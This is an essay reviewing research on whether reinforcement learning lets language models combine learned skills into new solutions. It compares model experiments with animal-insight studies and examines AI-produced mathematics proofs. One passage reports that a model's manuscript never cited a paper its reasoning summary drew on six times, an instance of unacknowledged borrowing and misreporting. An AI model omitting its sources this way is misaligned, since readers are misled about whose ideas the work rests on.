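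The researchers chained these problems together, so that the answer to one became part of the next. In supervised training, they trained one copy of the model on two-part chains and another on only the separate problems. They then trained both copies with reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts. The copy trained on two-part chains improved substantially, and the other did not improve at all. Krishnamurthy and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning can extend a model's ability to combine skills but does not create it, and they noted that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result.

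But Yuan and colleagues began reinforcement learning with pairs, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues began with chains of three or more. In the second study, a model that had never seen a chain had to get at least three parts right to earn any reward, and it may never have done so. Repeating that study with two-part chains at the start of reinforcement learning would test this explanation.

In another experiment, the same researchers found that reinforcement learning can help a model choose between old skills without joining them into a longer sequence. They taught a model to solve each kind of problem by working either forwards or backwards, choosing the method at random. Reinforcement learning soon taught it which method suited which problem, and its accuracy on harder problems rose from 47% to about 96%. Copies that had been taught only one method ended at 58% (forwards) and 51% (backwards).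 The researchers saw no new method emerge in any copy. The model's potential gains from reinforcement learning depended heavily on which methods it had already learned.

### Why a few early successes matter

These experiments all used a reinforcement learning method called GRPO, or a close variant. For each problem, the model produces a group of answers. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. If every answer is wrong, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from that problem. Yuan and colleagues discarded any problem on which all 16 answers were right or all were wrong.

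Köhler raised essentially this objection to learning by chance. A model can have every component skill and still never have combined them, like an ape that has never put a stick behind a banana.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tested this idea directly with two operations on five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and operation G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applied to 48213, F gives 82134, and G then gives 12134. Each combined problem used two to four operations, including at least one F and one G. The model earned a reward only if the answer and every intermediate step were correct.

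Qu trained three small models differently, then gave each the same reinforcement learning on combined problems. The table shows the percentage of new combined problems each model answered correctly in a single attempt, before and after reinforcement learning. The figures for after reinforcement learning are averages over three runs.

| Training before reinforcement learning | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
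|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 100 combined examples | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G separately, then 100 combined examples | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| F and G separately, then 300 combined examples | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

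After learning F and G separately, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly on its own, but none solved any of the 150 combined problems, even with 64 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, two of the three still solved none. When the models were given 100 combined examples before reinforcement learning, all three solved some problems, and reinforcement learning then produced large gains.

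Gemma was the exception, improving from zero to 47.6% without any combined examples. Qu looked through Gemma's training records and found that, before reinforcement learning, it could solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, or roughly one success in 21,000 answers. At that rate, a test of 150 problems with 64 attempts each would find no successes about 64% of the time. So a model can score zero on a fairly large test and still succeed often enough for training to start. Qu looked for these successes only after seeing the result, so this explanation is plausible but was not predicted in advance.

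After 100 combined examples, reinforcement learning also increased the number of problems Qwen3 could solve within 64 attempts, not just its reliability. Its pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, rose from 18% to 48%. Gemma's pass@64 was already 98.7% after 300 examples, so it had little left to improve except reliability.

Much of the disagreement between the papers can be explained by whether the model sometimes solved the problems early in training. Yue and colleagues' base models could already solve most of the benchmark problems, so reinforcement learning mainly made them more reliable. Yuan and colleagues' model could solve pairs some of the time, and what it learned from pairs carried over to deeper nests. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model, without any two-part examples, probably had no successes to learn from. Sun and colleagues' results need a different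 explanation. Their training never included combined problems, so even a model that could sometimes solve them received no reward for doing so.

Qu proposes measuring how often the model already produces a complete solution and how well it performs each component skill before starting reinforcement learning. If both are high, reinforcement learning should mostly improve reliability. If the model has the skills but almost never produces a complete solution, it first needs easier problems or some examples that combine the skills. If it lacks a component skill, it needs training on that skill.

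The component-skill measure was less informative than one might expect. After 300 combined examples, the models that had never learned G separately still failed nearly every test of G on its own, but they used G correctly in some combined answers. Reinforcement learning raised their scores to between 17% and 40%. Qu accepts that the experiments don't show any benefit from testing component skills in addition to counting complete solutions. The skills themselves still seem to help, since the same 100 combined examples didn't improve models that had learned only F.

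Shin and colleagues found the same dependence on early successes using Yuan and colleagues' string functions. They trained a very small model on single functions and pairs, then tried reinforcement learning on chains of five. The model never produced a correct answer, even when they doubled the number of attempts, so it never received a reward.

They then had the model work through the five functions one at a time, feeding each result into the next step, and trained it briefly on the assembled answers. The model produced every step itself, using the researchers' rule for joining them. Only 77% of the answers were correct, but reinforcement learning worked steadily after this warm-up. The warm-up made much less difference on short Python programs, where reinforcement learning could already find successes without help. With it, the model reached 55.6% accuracy using half the compute, compared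 with 54.3% using the full amount without it.

Bridges and colleagues' bumblebees needed similar help with their two-step box, in the form of a temporary reward on the first step.

### Comparing the models with the pigeons

In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) used groups that match the pigeon controls fairly closely. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on invented biographies. The two skills were recalling facts from training and using new facts supplied with the question. A question combining them might name a company's new chief editor and ask for the job of the editor's business partner, which the model had to recall.

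A copy of the model that had learned both skills separately, but had never practised a combined question, answered between 24% and 35% of the combined questions correctly, depending on how unfamiliar the chain of relationships was. A copy trained on combined questions got 90% right on familiar kinds of chain, but only 18% when a chain included a kind of relationship it had never practised. When the researchers then applied reinforcement learning to combined questions, only the copy that had learned both skills separately did well on every kind of test.

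The table sets the groups side by side.

| Training before the test | Pigeons | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| One component skill missing | Two birds had not learned to push, and neither pushed the box in 45 minutes | Qu: no model with F alone solved a combined problem, even after reinforcement learning on such problems |
| Every skill, with no reward for the combination | 11 of 13 birds solved the box problem, one after extra training | Qu: no successes for any of three models. Cheng and colleagues: 24–35% correct |
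| Every skill, then reward for the combination | No such group | Qu: one of three models improved. Cheng and colleagues: large gains |
| Every skill, then combined examples and reward | No such group | Qu: all three models improved |

Animals and language models both do much worse when they lack a component skill, but they differ once they have every skill. The pigeons joined their skills during the test, before anyone had rewarded them for doing so, while Qu's models did not, and two of those models still failed when a reward was available. Most of the improvements in these papers came from training on combinations, so the improved models are more like Pastore's canary, which learned its sequence through reward. Cheng and colleagues' result of 24–35% is the closest match to what the pigeons did, though it is much less reliable.

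The tests may explain part of the difference. A pigeon could see the box move after every push and keep correcting its course for several minutes. The bird that pushed aimlessly for more than 14 minutes before it succeeded was in effect making many attempts within a single test, so its success is more like a high pass@k than a correct first answer. Qu's models received no feedback until they had finished an answer. A fairer comparison would test a model on a withheld combination in a setting where it could act, see the result and try something else, as it can when it writes and runs a program.

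Small details of training may matter too. Cook and Fowler's pigeon 2B had all the necessary skills but failed until they revised its training. A model that writes down the result of F could go on to apply G, through something like automatic chaining, but only if the text then looks enough like the problems on which it learned G. Training G in more varied formats, without combining it with F, would show whether the zeros in Qu's table occur because the model can't combine the skills or just because the layout is unfamiliar.

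### Larger models and more realistic tasks

Nearly all the controlled experiments used models with one to eight billion parameters, on tasks that researchers invented to keep the skills separate. Qu and Yuan and colleagues both acknowledge that real problems are harder to break into parts. A mathematical proof can have several valid routes, and it isn't obvious which component skills each one needs.

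Shin and colleagues' experiment with text-processing commands is closer to real work. They taught 119 individual commands to Qwen3.5-2B but left 30 of them out of all the practice on chains. The trained model got 88% of chains right when it had practised every command in chains, 73% when one command was new to chains, and 46% when every command was. As a test of withheld combinations, the result is moderately encouraging, because the model could often use a command in a chain for the first time, though much less reliably than commands it had already used in chains.

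Another experiment tested models with two, four and nine billion parameters on questions that require several facts in sequence, such as the year in which the person who issued a certain proclamation died. The models first learned to answer the single steps, then trained on full questions using answers assembled from their own single-step answers. All three models improved, the smallest one least. In the first round, 45% of the smallest model's assembled answers were correct, against 65% of the largest model's. The largest model's better component skills therefore gave it more accurate answers to learn from, but the experiment doesn't show that larger models combine skills more readily without such practice.

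None of these papers reports the full experiment, in which some copies of a model lack one of the skills and others lack only the combination, on a frontier model. Frontier models' discoveries in mathematics can't substitute for this experiment, because outsiders don't know which combinations were in the pretraining data. But a developer could use Yuan and colleagues' method to teach a large model invented functions one at a time, then ask it to nest them, without rewarding the combination. The model might well succeed on the first attempt, because it has had so much practice combining other things. Yuan and colleagues' Countdown result gives some reason to expect this, since practice combining string functions helped with arithmetic.

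## Novelty in large models whose training data cannot be fully checked

When a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, solves a hard problem, something in its training might explain the success, just as something in Kandula the elephant's past might explain his. Outsiders can't check, because developers rarely describe the training in detail. But unlike Kandula's first seven years, which nobody recorded, a model's training text is stored in files that its developer can search. A few developers also publish their training data, so researchers can use those models to find out how much such a search reveals.

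### Looking for the answer in the training data

The simplest check is for contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. Developers usually search for long runs of identical words, which misses reworded questions. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) measured how much such filters miss in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. The researchers compared texts by meaning instead of wording and found equivalents of 78% of the problems they checked from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and exact copies of half the puzzles in a logic test called ZebraLogic.

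Training a model on reworded test questions raised its score on those questions and on others from the same test that it had never been trained on. Finding a match for a test question in the training data therefore doesn't show that the model merely recalled the answer. A search that finds no match is also hard to interpret, because the key idea may appear in another field under another name.

A second method estimates which training documents influenced an answer. Ideally, researchers would retrain the model without each document and see how the answer changes, but that takes far too much computation. Instead, they approximate the effect from the small adjustments that training on each document would make to the model's parameters.

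Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated which of five million pretraining documents most influenced the answers of two Cohere models. For factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of questions with the smaller model and 37% with the larger. For simple mathematical problems, the figures were about 7% and zero. The influential documents for those problems tended to demonstrate a method, such as a formula or code for finding the slope of a line, and a document that helped with one slope problem tended to help with others.

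This was early evidence that a large model can apply a learned procedure to a problem whose answer it hasn't stored. But the mathematics was elementary, and five million documents are a small sample of the pretraining text, so the rest could have contained some of the answers.

*Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) used estimates of how training examples influence a model to reweight those examples. Hard mathematics examples appeared to help with both mathematics and programming, while easy programming examples appeared to help most with programming. After the reweighting, a seven-billion-parameter model's score rose from 10% to 20% on a mathematics competition and from 33.8% to 35.3% on a programming test. The competition has only 30 problems, so the first gain amounts to three more correct answers. Influence estimates also require access to the model's settings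 as well as its data, so outside researchers cannot make them for the leading models.

Testing a model on problems written after its training requires neither. For a project called First Proof, mathematicians set problems from their own research whose solutions they haven't published. Johnson, in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, reports that 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade one round. Across four AI systems, seven of the ten problems received a passing grade. Pooling the four systems raises the score, as giving one model several attempts would, and ten problems is a very small sample. A model also can't have memorized a solution that was kept secret, but it may have memorized a proof of something very similar.

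### Retrieval that looked like discovery

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed status from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025. Some had been solved years earlier, but the website still listed them as open.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced in a post that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers that he had missed. Weil deleted the post.

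Finding those papers was useful, since an old paper may solve a problem without mentioning Erdős. But it was retrieval, and searching the training data might not have revealed that, because a model with web access can look up a paper while it works. The episode also shows that a problem's being listed as "open" is weak evidence that a solution is new when few people have looked for one.

Retrieval is harder to spot in work that has no definite answer to compare. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 AI-written research proposals and papers, rather than rate how original they seemed. The experts judged that 24% either paraphrased an existing method step by step or borrowed heavily from earlier work, and the researchers checked these cases with the people who wrote the originals. The AI-written documents did not credit the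 earlier work, and automatic plagiarism detectors mostly missed the copying.

An originality rating therefore means little if the rater hasn't searched for a source. The 24% misses any case whose source the experts didn't know or find. It may still be too high, because people who are told to look for similarities will find some that don't matter.

### Problems that had no answer to retrieve

In July 2025, several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) points out that Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers, so solving them showed little about the models' ability to do research. In May 2026, an OpenAI chatbot settled the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry, after a straightforward query. According to Scientific American's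 *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, experts called the method "clever" and "elegant".

By the end of the year such results were common. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. The list now includes the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November working with internal Claude models.

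For famous open problems, researchers can rule out retrieval of a finished answer without checking the training data. A model can only retrieve an answer that already exists, and specialists follow these problems so closely that they would almost certainly know of a published solution. This reasoning is much weaker for the obscure Erdős problems.

It also doesn't show how the models succeeded. One suspicion was that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which a fast machine might do by trying many candidates, without any new theory. djbinder found no support for this. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Brute search is therefore unlikely to explain all the AI results. This doesn't show whether the proofs contain new ideas, because someone can prove a theorem by patiently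 applying a standard method.

The count also does not separate the machine's contribution from the human one, since it includes results by people who relied heavily on AI. OpenAI's large collection of proofs is easier to interpret, because an unreleased model generated most of it. 凤凰网's *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that as of late November OpenAI had posed about 4,000 research questions and published 730 manuscripts, grouped into 375 series. Most questions therefore probably led to nothing it chose to publish. The selected results took an average of about three hours of computation at the level of ChatGPT Pro.

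### Matrix multiplication, old parts and new

The best-studied result in that collection concerns matrices, which are square tables of numbers. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the obvious way takes about n³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81, and researchers have since tried to lower the exponent, written ω. Decades of work had brought it down to about 2.371 by 2024 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). It can't be below 2, because the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

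On 2 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the exponent ω is at most 9/4. On 24 November it released a proof that ω is also at least 9/4, which makes it exactly 9/4. The first proof is easier to analyze because it is only 13 pages long and several groups of specialists have rewritten it.

It relies on multiplying polynomials, which takes surprisingly few multiplications. To multiply 1 + 2x by 3 + 4x, the school method uses four multiplications, but three are enough: 1 × 3 = 3, 2 × 4 = 8, and (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) = 21. Subtracting the first two results from the third gives 10, so the answer is 3 + 10x + 8x². In general, if the two polynomials have a and b coefficients, a + b − 1 multiplications are enough. Mathematicians have known this for a long time.

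The proof then works out how much matrix multiplication one can extract from this cheap operation. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, present the argument using a score adapted from one that Coppersmith and Winograd introduced in 1990. Let P(a, b) be the score for multiplying polynomials with a and b coefficients. It follows these rules:

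- P(1, b) = b, because multiplying one number by a row of b numbers is already a very thin matrix multiplication.
- P(a, b) = P(b, a).
- As b increases one step at a time, the gains in P(a, b) never get larger.
- P(a, 4a − 1) is at least 3 × P(a, a).
- P(a, a) is at most (2a − 1)^(3/ω), because the multiplication is so cheap.

The first four rules imply that P(a, a) is at least a^(4/3). In rough outline, stretching one polynomial from a to about 4a coefficients at least triples the score, so it adds at least 2P(a, a) over about 3a steps. The gain per step never grows, so the first step must add at least the average, 2P(a, a)/(3a). Lengthening the other polynomial by one coefficient adds the same amount. Lengthening both therefore adds about 4P(a, a)/(3a), and a quantity that grows at this rate grows like a^(4/3).

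If ω were 2.371, then for two polynomials with a million coefficients each, the first four rules would require a score of at least 100 million, but the last would limit it to about 94 million. This contradiction disappears for polynomials of every size only if ω is 9/4 or less.

The rules about gains and tripling depend on a step that adds up the scores of several computations even though they share an input, such as multiplying one polynomial by several others. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) explains that earlier methods discarded most of these computations to stop them interfering with each other, keeping at most one block for each shared variable, while the new step keeps every block. The new step requires five times as many copies as blocks, but this overhead stops mattering as the problem grows.

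The table draws mainly on Xie's list of what the proof reuses.

| Part of the proof | What existed before | What the proof added |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing computations by numerical scores | Strassen's theory from the 1980s, and a 2026 paper by Alman and Li with a similar plan, which OpenAI's manuscript doesn't cite | A way to get a bound on ω from polynomial multiplication |
| Cheap polynomial multiplication | Standard | Its use as a stepping stone to matrix multiplication |
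| Separating computations that share an input | A Fourier technique from Cohn and Umans, Strassen's approximation method and a counting argument from information theory | The combination, which keeps every computation |
| The rules about gains and tripling | Known algebra, for the rule about gains | The two rules themselves, which force the score to grow |

Doğan and colleagues provide a good test of which part mattered. They applied the separation step, without longer polynomials, to a small computation that Strassen had described in 1987. This gives ω < 2.3212, a better bound than any researchers had obtained from the method that dominated the field for more than thirty years. Strassen's computation had been in the literature for 39 years, so the missing part was the separation step.

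Whether to call that step recombination depends on how finely one divides the proof. Each ingredient is old, but Xie found no earlier work that combined them this way. That search isn't very strong evidence of novelty on its own, because AI systems did it and Xie calls the verdicts provisional. Specialists' reactions are better evidence. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, credit the proof with "new ideas", and several other researchers quickly adopted the separation step. If it had been a familiar trick, people who had worked on the exponent for years would probably have used it already.

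Amanov and colleagues also listed the proof's ingredients and the rules for combining them, then proved that no combination gives a bound below 9/4. Debates about recombination seldom allow such an exact limit on what a given set of parts can produce.

To show that 9/4 is the true exponent, OpenAI's model had to prove that no method does better, which took a very different, 111-page argument. As Maier describes it, the argument supposes that a faster algorithm exists. One could then use it to repeatedly shrink a network that checks whether all the items in a list are different. Another proof, which OpenAI released the same day, shows that such networks can't shrink below a certain size, so the faster algorithm can't exist. Earlier lower bounds had shown only that a constant multiple of n² multiplications is necessary, which doesn't rule out an exponent of 2.

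Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that two outside mathematicians noticed after publication that the part about lists was a discovery in its own right. For problems of this kind, researchers had previously proved only that the size of a circuit must grow in proportion to the length of the list. The new proof shows that it must grow faster. Nobody had asked the model for this result, and OpenAI hadn't pointed it out.

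Retrieval of a finished answer can't explain any of this. A model that repeated its training text on ω would have reported an upper bound of 2.371 and that the true value is widely believed to be 2. But the lower bound is too recent for anyone to have separated its old ideas from its new ones, as Xie did for the upper bound. It may contain more new ideas, or it may rest on older work that nobody has yet recognised in it.

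### How the other proofs were made

A single proof could be unusual, so a broader survey by Xie is useful. It covers 38 of the 372 groups of manuscripts in OpenAI's October release. For each group, an AI system read the proof, identified up to three main techniques, and compared them with earlier literature. For some groups, it relied on its training instead of a new search. Xie chose famous problems, so the sample is weak evidence about the other groups.

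The model often applied an established theorem in an unfamiliar setting. To prove that Thompson's group F, an infinite algebraic object, lacks a property called amenability, it used a 1983 theorem about functions that move every point by at least some fixed amount. In a manuscript on patterns in the factors of whole numbers, it used a 2009 theorem by the computer scientist Mark Braverman about simple electronic circuits. These uses are similar to what the pigeons did, though recognizing that a theorem about circuits applies to whole numbers is much harder than seeing a banana across a small chamber.

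Other proof techniques looked newer. One proof shows that however you colour the plane with five colours, some two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. The model proved that a colouring of the whole plane without such a pair exists exactly when a weaker and better-behaved kind of colouring does, and then ruled out the weaker kind. Xie found no precedent for this method. A natural alternative is to have a computer search for a finite set of points that can't be coloured without such a pair.

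Some proofs also used results that the model had proved itself. A manuscript on whether a computer can decide which equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other manuscripts from the same release. This complicates the deflationary argument, which starts from the premise that the animal had learned every component skill before the test. A model that proves a theorem and then uses it has produced one of the components itself. One can reply that the model learned to prove theorems in training, but that is a much less specific explanation than a pigeon's weeks of practice with a box.

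The survey also found evidence of unacknowledged borrowing. The central idea of a proof about fast-moving charged particles resembles one from a 2025 paper by Cheverry and Ibrahim. The published summary of the model's reasoning cites that paper six times, but the finished manuscript never mentions it. The model therefore had access to the idea, and someone who read only the manuscript would have given the model too much credit. Such a summary can reveal a source that a search by topic would miss but, as with any written reasoning, a source's absence from it doesn't prove that the model didn't use that source.

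Xie found no new theory on the scale of those that have reorganised whole areas of mathematics. This limits what the proofs show, but it is a weak basis for predicting what models can't do, because such theories are also rare in human work and mathematicians usually recognise them only after years of use.

### What mathematicians say about understanding

Many mathematicians think that counting solved problems misses the purpose of solving them. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accept that models "can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics". But they object, as 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026) explains in detail, that a solved problem is only a proxy for insight. Solving a famous problem used to mark progress because it normally required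 a new idea that others could then simplify, teach and use. If companies treat the number of solutions as a score, they may settle whether a great many statements are true or false while producing very few ideas that anyone absorbs.

The medallists also complained that companies announced some solutions in a hurry, without identifying the new methods or citing earlier work, which raises questions of plagiarism. They wrote this in September, before the October release, and the missing citations that Xie found suggest the complaint had merit. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* argues that listing human authors on a proof generated by an AI would be misleading, but this argument addresses who produced the proof and leaves open whose ideas went into it.

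*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) reports that more than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week. In one response, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agrees that understanding is the real value of mathematics but thinks the meaning of understanding changes over time. Mathematicians already accept proofs spread over thousands of pages that no individual can fully grasp. He expects groups of people to interpret AI proofs in much the same way.

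In *The End of Mathematics*, Daniel Litt (2026) imagines a future in which AI is far better than people at mathematics, yet progress stalls amid an explosion of output. He says this is not a prediction, and a month later, in *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) set out a more hopeful plan for institutions that deepen human understanding. Braverman, whose circuit theorem the model had borrowed, argues in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026) that asking only what will happen to mathematics turns mathematicians into spectators, when they could be deciding what they want to happen.

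The matrix proofs give some support to both sides. OpenAI's proof of the upper bound didn't construct an algorithm, but within six weeks researchers had written at least eight papers that simplified or extended it. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) generalised the proof's tripling step and used the result to build explicit algorithms with exponents arbitrarily close to 9/4. The upper bound did lead to the kind of shared understanding that the medallists want, and people produced most of that understanding. The lower bound had been public for only six days when Maier wrote about it, and no specialist had yet published an assessment. A computer has checked that the exponent is 9/4, but this check doesn't identify which of the 111 pages contain an idea worth teaching.

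## Criteria for calling a solution new

Epstein and colleagues traced their pigeons' solution to past learning almost step by step, yet they concluded in their 1984 paper that the successes "must consequently be regarded as genuinely novel". Their reasons were that they had never taught a bird to push the box towards the banana and had extinguished pushing while the banana was in view.

A solution can be new even when past learning explains how the solver reached it, because novelty depends on whether the solver had reached it before. *Rethinking creative intelligence* (Shevlin, 2020) describes how the animal trainer Karen Pryor rewarded rough-toothed porpoises for any action outside their known repertoire, such as a backflip. This reward learning soon led the porpoises to produce many actions that nobody had seen from them before.

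A reviewer of Shevlin's paper suggested that behaviour should count as creative only if reinforcement learning can't explain it. Shevlin doubted this because a long tradition, from Thorndike to modern neural networks, traces even sophisticated human thinking to reward and association. If that tradition is right, nobody would count as creative under the reviewer's criterion.

### New to whom, and in how much detail

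The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new to human history. The box solution was new to each pigeon, though Köhler's chimpanzees had found it seventy years earlier. The proof that the matrix multiplication exponent is at most 9/4 was new to human history, unlike the solutions to Erdős problems that GPT-5 found in old papers.

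Novelty to the world is easier to check for a famous problem, but it is a poor measure of the solver's ability. If a mathematician had published the same proof a week earlier, the model's proof would not have been the first, but it would have been just as impressive. Novelty to the solver is a better measure, but checking it for a language model requires the training data.

Both versions face Shevlin's objection that whether an action is new depends on how finely we describe it. He imagines a comedian choosing an opening joke from a set she has told many times, and a jazz musician who improvises every night. If we describe their actions in enough detail, everything they do is new, because nobody repeats a performance exactly. Hardly anything is new if we describe actions loosely, since a painter who tries an unfamiliar form is still painting. A crow that bends a wire has likewise done something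 new if we call it "bending wire", but perhaps not if we call it "shaping a tool".

Boden tries to exclude trivial novelty by requiring surprise. *Beyond Stochastic Parrots* (Moody, 2025), a thesis on whether language models can be scientifically creative, illustrates trivial novelty with a book in which someone has changed one word. It is technically a new book, but nobody would think of it as one. However, surprise depends on the audience. Someone who had watched the pigeons' training would be less surprised by the result than someone who saw only the film of the test.

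Researchers often measure the novelty of text by how unusual its short sequences of words are. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) compared this measure with human judgements. Unusual sequences predicted creativity to some extent, but readers judged the vast majority of the most unusual expressions not to be creative, and some creative expressions used common ones. An answer that matches nothing in a model's training text may therefore contain no new idea.

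Problem solving at least avoids the long dispute over whether a creative product must have value, because a solution has to work. A random string of letters can't count as one. Creativity in general may be broader. Moody reports that the philosophers Alison Hills and Alexander Bird consider Frege's attempt to derive mathematics from logic creative, even though it turned out to be inconsistent.

### Requiring that no part was learned

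Under the strictest criterion, a solution is new only if the solver had learned none of its component skills. Few people defend this openly. The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner comes closest among the writers Shevlin discusses. She thinks creativity needs some independence from what a person already knows, but this is a much weaker requirement than starting from nothing. More often, people assume the strict criterion without stating it when they complain that a solution isn't new. For example, Shevlin mentions the worry that animals solve problems like Köhler's only when they already have the component behaviours, which might suggest that they can't reach "truly novel" solutions.

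Human beings would fail this test too. The psychologist Robert Weisberg has long argued that human insight depends on prior knowledge and ordinary thinking. In 1981, he and Joseph Alba gave people the nine-dot puzzle and told them to draw outside the square. Most still couldn't solve it, though the hint should have been enough if insight consisted only of dropping a bad assumption. Experience with simpler dot puzzles did help.

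Famous discoveries also combine existing ideas. *Combinatorial Creativity* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2025) cites research that models nearly all of the most influential discoveries and inventions this way, including Gutenberg's printing press and Darwin's theory of natural selection. The mathematician Henri Poincaré described ideas colliding in his mind until pairs locked together.

This evidence is weak support for the claim that discovery works by combining older ideas, because once we know the answer, we can usually find some set of older ideas that adds up to it. But it is strong enough to reject the strict criterion that a new solution must have no learned parts, unless its defenders can give an example of a human discovery that meets it. Darwin's discovery doesn't meet this criterion, so failing to meet it can't show what pigeons or language models lack.

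Weisberg's standard for creativity is very low. In a passage that Shevlin quotes, Weisberg writes that "any novel product, produced intentionally, is creative", whether or not anyone ever values it. By this standard, the hard question about the pigeons is whether they pushed the box intentionally, which their training history doesn't settle.

### Solving a withheld combination

A more useful criterion is success on a combination withheld from training, which is in effect why Epstein and colleagues called the performance novel. Experimenters can control what they withhold, and other people can check it.

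In research on language, Schapiro and colleagues describe a similar idea, *systematicity*, as the ability to recombine known parts, as when someone who has learned "black" and "dog" separately understands "black dog". *Productivity* is the ability to go beyond the lengths seen in training. Someone who has learned long division on problems like 82 ÷ 16 shows productivity by solving 1,555 ÷ 171. Yuan and colleagues' language model needed both abilities because it had to nest functions it had never combined and nest them more deeply than in training.

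The best objection to this criterion is that a withheld combination can still be very close to a trained one. Yuan and colleagues' model, unlike the pigeons, had practised combining other functions, so it had learned a general method that it could reuse. A solver can also reach a withheld combination by luck, like the pigeon that pushed its box about aimlessly until the box ended up in the right place.

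Danón (2022), in *Conceptual recombination and stimulus-independence in non-human animals*, offers a way to grade recombination by how far an animal's thoughts can depart from what it perceives and has experienced. She starts from a distinction by the philosopher Elisabeth Camp. Some creatures can combine concepts only when a suitable stimulus prompts them, while others can do so spontaneously. Danón divides each of Camp's categories in two:

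- **Narrow, prompted by a stimulus.** The animal represents only what is in front of it. Avocets and stilts, two kinds of shorebird, attack gulls more aggressively when they have eggs, which gulls eat, than when they have chicks.
- **Broad, prompted by a stimulus.** Something present can make the animal represent something distant. A honeybee that follows another bee's dance learns where to find food.
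- **Lean and spontaneous.** The animal can think of an absent situation without a cue, but only one that it has experienced or has an inborn representation of. Great apes saw an experimenter hide frozen juice and a grape. They went for the juice after five minutes, but for the grape after an hour, when the juice would have melted.
- **Robust and spontaneous.** The animal can represent a situation that is new to both its own experience and its inborn knowledge.

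Danón's main example of the robust kind is a New Caledonian crow named Betty. Another crow had taken the hooked wire, so Betty bent a straight one into a hook and lifted out a bucket of food. Shevlin cites later evidence that wild crows of this species bend twigs in a similar way, which makes Betty's hook look less like an invention. In another of Danón's examples, four hand-reared rooks also bent wire into hooks. This example avoids the objection because wild rooks don't use tools. But as Danón acknowledges, it is hard to establish what an animal has experienced before, so even this example is tentative.

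Under Danón's scheme, the pigeons in the 1984 experiment would show only lean recombination if they imagined a box under a banana, because they had often seen that arrangement. Epstein's later three-skill pigeon had never seen it, so imagining it would count as robust recombination. But if automatic chaining explains the performance, none of the birds needed to imagine anything. The scheme applies to thoughts, so it can't be used to classify a performance without other evidence that a thought produced it.

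### Measuring novelty by degree

A withheld combination can show only whether a solution is new. Schapiro and colleagues wanted to measure degrees of novelty, so they built an artificial task in which they could calculate how novel and how useful each answer was. They represent ideas as points in a network and the relations between them as lettered links. A small language model first learns the individual links, then has to write out a route between two distant points from memory, using certain letters and avoiding others.

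The score has two parts:

- Novelty: N = a × h + b × S
- Utility: U = (1 + c × i)(1 + d × x) if the route is valid and obeys every rule, and 0 otherwise

Here h is the number of links in the route. S is the average surprise of those links, where a link's surprise is −log w and w is how common its letter is. The rules require i letters and forbid x letters, and a, b, c and d are positive constants the researchers choose. A model's creativity is its average value of N × U.

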